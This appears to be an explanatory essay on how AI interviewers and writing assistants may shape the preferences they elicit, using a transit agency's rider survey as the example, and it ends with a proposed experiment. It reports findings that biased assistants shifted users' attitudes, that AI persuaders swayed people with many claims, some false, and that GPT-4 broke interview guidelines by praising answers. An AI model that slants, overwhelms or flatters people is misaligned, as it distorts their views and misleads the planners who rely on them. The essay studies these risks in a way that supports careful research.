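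People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for the position it supported in their posts. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant's text supported social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction.

Only 30% of participants whose view the assistant opposed, and 10% of those it agreed with, said its suggestions were unbalanced. Laziness doesn't fully explain the results, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and even people who spent four to six minutes on their posts leaned towards the assistant's side.

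*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position. The effect isn't limited to subjects people hardly care about, since the issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

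Open argument has a larger effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. In the first two experiments, AI systems moved people 13.9 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. Elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3 points, and 9.7 after coaching.

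The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's advantage over the neutral chat had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An interview could therefore affect a decision the agency makes next week but have little effect on riders' opinions a year later.

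An interviewer that only asks questions makes few claims, so it should have much less influence than these persuaders. But Jakesch and colleagues' assistant influenced people with suggestions of a sentence or two, and the researchers point out that a model can favour one view without anyone intending it to. Neither experiment measured how much a neutral interviewer shifts people's views. Until someone measures this, a transit agency can keep its interviewer's turns short, let it state only facts from a sheet that planners have checked, and count the claims it makes in a sample of transcripts.

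### Wording, order and topics

The wording of a question can influence the answer even if it contains no argument. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that a programme would save 200 people for certain, and 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Another group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and only 22% chose it.

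"This plan keeps a bus for 95% of residents" and "this plan leaves 5% of residents without a bus" also describe the same network. A language model that writes each question from scratch might use the first wording with Ana and the second with Ben, and the agency would mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in their priorities. Giving both percentages in every question avoids this. If that makes the questions too long, the agency can assign the wordings at random and compare the results.

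Order is easy to control when the questions are fixed. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reviews research on AI systems that conduct surveys by voice, and notes that none of the three studies it covers reported the AI inventing questions or asking them out of order. The agency could therefore shuffle its comparisons for each rider and have a language model read them out.

Open interviews are harder to control. The same review cites evidence that different standing instructions can greatly change how an AI interviewer behaves and what it asks. The interviewer in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), which questioned 1,058 people about the economic effects of AI, had instructions to ask open, non-leading questions. But models don't always follow such instructions. In Wuttke and colleagues' small comparison, GPT-4 broke the interviewing guidelines by praising people's answers.

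Praise matters because people take an AI's responses seriously. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of cases when the AI disagreed, and in 0.3% when it agreed. The researchers had told them that the AI was trained in the task, and deferring to it makes sense when there is a right answer. Nobody can be trained to know what Ana wants from her bus service, but she might still reconsider her answer if the interviewer sounds doubtful about it.

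The choice of topics can distort a transcript even if every question is neutral. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), suggestions from an AI writing assistant affected which ideas people developed. The researchers compare this to the way news coverage affects which issues the public considers important, although they caution that their study can't strictly establish causation. If the interviewer's first three follow-up questions are about late buses, Ana's transcript will contain a lot about late buses, and a predictor could easily conclude that punctuality is her main concern.

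Su and colleagues limited this kind of steering by fixing ten topics in advance. A language model wrote each person one question per topic, then asked three to five follow-ups about anything unclear or characteristic, quoting the person's own words. In a comparison of the texts, questions on the same topic were much more alike across participants than questions on different topics. This makes transcripts easier to compare, but whoever chooses the topics also influences the interviews.

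The agency could measure the effect of the interviewer's instructions by writing two versions that seem equally neutral and using each with a random half of the riders. If the two halves have clearly different average weights, the instructions partly explain the result.

### What people say they would pay

Even a neutral questioner can get an inaccurate answer, because people who say "yes" in a survey don't have to act on it. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay *hypothetical bias*. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies that had measured both amounts. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35. The average was about 2.6, because people in a few of the studies greatly overstated what they would pay.

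Ana's weights imply that she would pay up to $2.00 more per ride to keep every outer route. She would really pay about $1.48 if she exaggerates by the median ratio, or about 77 cents if she exaggerates by the average ratio. The range is too wide for the agency to correct her answer by dividing it by a standard number.

The bias probably doesn't affect all of her weights equally. In the survey, she spends imaginary money, so she may give low fares too little weight compared with coverage and frequency. Her trade-off between coverage and frequency involves no payment, so it could be more accurate, though it is still hypothetical.

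Researchers can reduce the bias by reminding people of their budget, warning them that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, or explaining how the results will affect a real decision. But riders who believe their answers will affect the agency's decision also have a reason to exaggerate in favour of their own route.

A better check is to let some riders make a real choice. Hackenburg and colleagues offered one in their fourth experiment, letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. The researchers detected neither effect when they offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later. So a real choice straight after a conversation shows that people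 will act on what they said, but it doesn't show whether the conversation changed their preferences.

### Approving a wrong summary

Nearly everyone in Cuevas and colleagues' experiment agreed with the chatbot's summary of their answers. However, research on *choice blindness* suggests that people often approve an incorrect description of their views.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005) that introduced the idea of choice blindness. Participants saw photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice, and participants gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

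Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) extended this to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden slip of paper had come away, reversing the meaning of two statements. The experimenter then summed up the altered answer in a question, such as "so you do agree that" internet surveillance should be allowed.

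Participants noticed just under half of the altered answers, even counting those they only mentioned afterwards. In all, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original view. People who gave more extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice than others.

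In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to a political survey before a Swedish election, then added up the altered answers to show which side each person favoured. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the overall score. A summary of Ana's interview is similar to that score, because it combines many answers and she can't easily check it against each of them.

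A false summary may also change how people see themselves. According to *Depolarizing American voters*, voters who received false feedback about their survey answers saw themselves as more open to both candidates, at least briefly. The researchers think people inferred their opinions from the answers they had supposedly given. But in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions in a similar experiment in Argentina.

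These experiments don't prove that people have no real opinions. Participants had good reason to trust a form they had filled in themselves, and people may read a chatbot's summary more critically. But a fluent, mostly accurate summary could make a single error harder to notice.

Preferences about chatbot answers are vulnerable too. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI replies, and the researchers swapped their choice in 200 cases. Some participants did not report the swap but gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally chosen, so part of their original judgment had survived even though they had accepted the wrong reply.

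The questioner could ask Ana to explain each priority in her own words before she sees a summary, then compare the two. This is probably a better check than asking her "Is this right?" It could also ask how confident she is about each line. In Rieznik and colleagues' experiment, people were less confident about altered answers even when they had not noticed the change, so any line Ana is unsure about is worth another question.

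The value of approval depends on how many errors people catch. Suppose 10 of every 100 summaries contain a serious mistake, and riders notice half of these. They approve the 90 correct summaries and 5 wrong ones, so about 5% of the approved summaries are still wrong. If riders catch only 22% of mistakes, as in the Swedish survey, about 8% are wrong, which is hardly better than the 10% without asking riders at all. To measure how closely its riders read, the agency could put a deliberate error into a few summaries, count how many riders correct it, and show everyone the right version straight afterwards.

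### Candour with a machine

People may also hide what they think. A rider who often dodges the fare, or who opposes a new route because of who might use it, may give a more respectable answer. Researchers call this *social desirability bias*. It might be weaker when a machine asks the questions, because people have no interviewer to impress.

Research from before chatbots gives some support for this. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who believed a person was controlling it. Frauke Kreuter and colleagues (2008) surveyed university graduates about matters such as poor grades and checked their answers against records. Graduates admitted more, and reported more accurately, on a web form than to a telephone interviewer. Results for a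 recorded voice on the telephone fell in between.

A chatbot with a warm, human-sounding voice might lose some of this advantage, though, because talking to it is more like a conversation than filling in a web form. Some of Geiecke and Jaravel's respondents felt free to be honest with the AI interviewer, but that doesn't show that they were. Fear of surveillance could also make people less candid. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which AI suggested follow-up questions during live interviews, and the interviewers worried about privacy when an AI system listens and transcribes. Ana may be less candid about skipping a fare if the agency that issues the fines is storing the recording.

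The agency can test candour by randomly assigning riders to a person, a chatbot or a plain form, and asking them all about something it can check. For example, it could compare the share of riders in each group who admit to dodging fares with the rate ticket inspectors find on the same routes. More admissions alone would not show more candour, because a careless rider might tick "yes" by mistake.

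### Accepting advice after answering questions

Answering questions can also change how people judge what comes next. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and an AI assistant that gave advice on everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or planning a trip. Each task had three firm requirements. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week.

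Half of the participants received a recommendation straight away. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves, and then received a recommendation based on their answers. Two of the three recommendations each participant received broke one of the requirements. For example, a person who wanted to install the lock might get a plan for doing so that broke the delivery requirement because the lock would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could have found the mistake by checking the recommendation against them.

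| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Recommendations with a broken requirement accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Rating for how well the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations fitted people's preferences better. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% of cases to 11%. But acceptance of faulty recommendations rose almost as much as acceptance of sound ones. Answering questions therefore made people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it. They also felt less need to double-check the advice, though they did not report trusting the assistant more.

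People were more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations when the broken requirement belonged to such a part, and 43% when it belonged to another part. They may have felt that they had already dealt with that part, or they may have read the text less closely because it visibly reflected their answer. Zheng and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because a recommendation that reflected someone's answer always followed a question. Participants also didn't have to live with the results, and might have read more carefully if they had been about to sign a lease.

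Suppose a questioner asks Ana about evening service, and she says she would like one more bus home. The questioner then recommends a network with a last bus at 10:30, although she has said she will not wait at her stop after ten. Given these results, she might accept the plan partly because it includes the extra bus she asked for. The agency would then record her acceptance as evidence that her time limit was flexible.

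Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system check requirements itself, especially those on subjects it has asked about, and prompt people to compare the recommendation with their requirements. When eliciting preferences, the system should also give less weight to a person's acceptance of one plan than to their choice between two. If Ana sees the 10:30 plan beside one with a last bus at 9:45, she has to consider the difference.

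### An experiment to separate learning from changing

None of the experiments above followed the same people from before a preference interview to a real choice some time after it. A transit agency working with researchers could do so in five steps:

1. Riders answer a set of comparisons between bus plans. Half of them skip this step, because committing to an answer could affect what they say later. Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking for opinions beforehand for this reason.
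2. The researchers randomly assign riders to one of four conversations: a chat about an unrelated subject, a fixed list of questions, an interview with the language model that the agency plans to use, or an interview with the same model under instructions to favour coverage.
3. Everyone answers the comparisons, including some new ones.
4. A month later, everyone answers them again.
5. Each rider then receives $10 in fare credit and can give any part of it to a fund that pays for Sunday buses on the outer routes. The agency must actually run the buses.

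The fourth group shows whether the experiment can detect influence. If the slanted interviewer has no measurable effect, finding no effect from the neutral one is only weak evidence that it doesn't influence people. The researchers would have to tell the fourth group about the slant afterwards and exclude their answers from the agency's decision.

Counting how many individuals change their answers would fill the gap in GATE's check. Suppose 25% of the riders the model interviews give a different answer the second time, compared with 15% of riders who chat about something else. The interview then probably accounts for the extra ten points, even if the average preference for coverage is the same in both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with one comparison per rider, the researchers would need about 250 riders in each group who answered both before and after. They could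 use fewer riders if each made several comparisons.

The pattern of results would help to explain what the interview did:

| What the researchers find | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Transcripts predict the answers from before the interview as well as those from after it | The questioner learned about preferences that riders already had |
| Answers move towards the questioner's slant, then move back within a month | The questioner influenced riders temporarily |
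| Answers change, but riders' earlier answers predict better how they use the credit | Riders said what they thought the questioner wanted to hear |
| Answers change in similar ways with the fixed questions and the neutral model, last a month, and predict how riders use the credit | The questions helped riders to work out what they wanted |

The last two rows depend on the credit, which tests only the trade-off between money and coverage. To test coverage against frequency, the agency could run both services for a trial month and see which ones riders use.

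The results would still be hard to interpret if the fixed questions and the neutral model changed riders' views in different directions, and both changes lasted and affected how riders use the credit. If people partly construct their preferences as they answer, there may be no earlier preference that shows which interview was right. The agency would then have to treat the choice of questioner as part of the decision about the buses, and let riders see and dispute the questions before it uses the answers.
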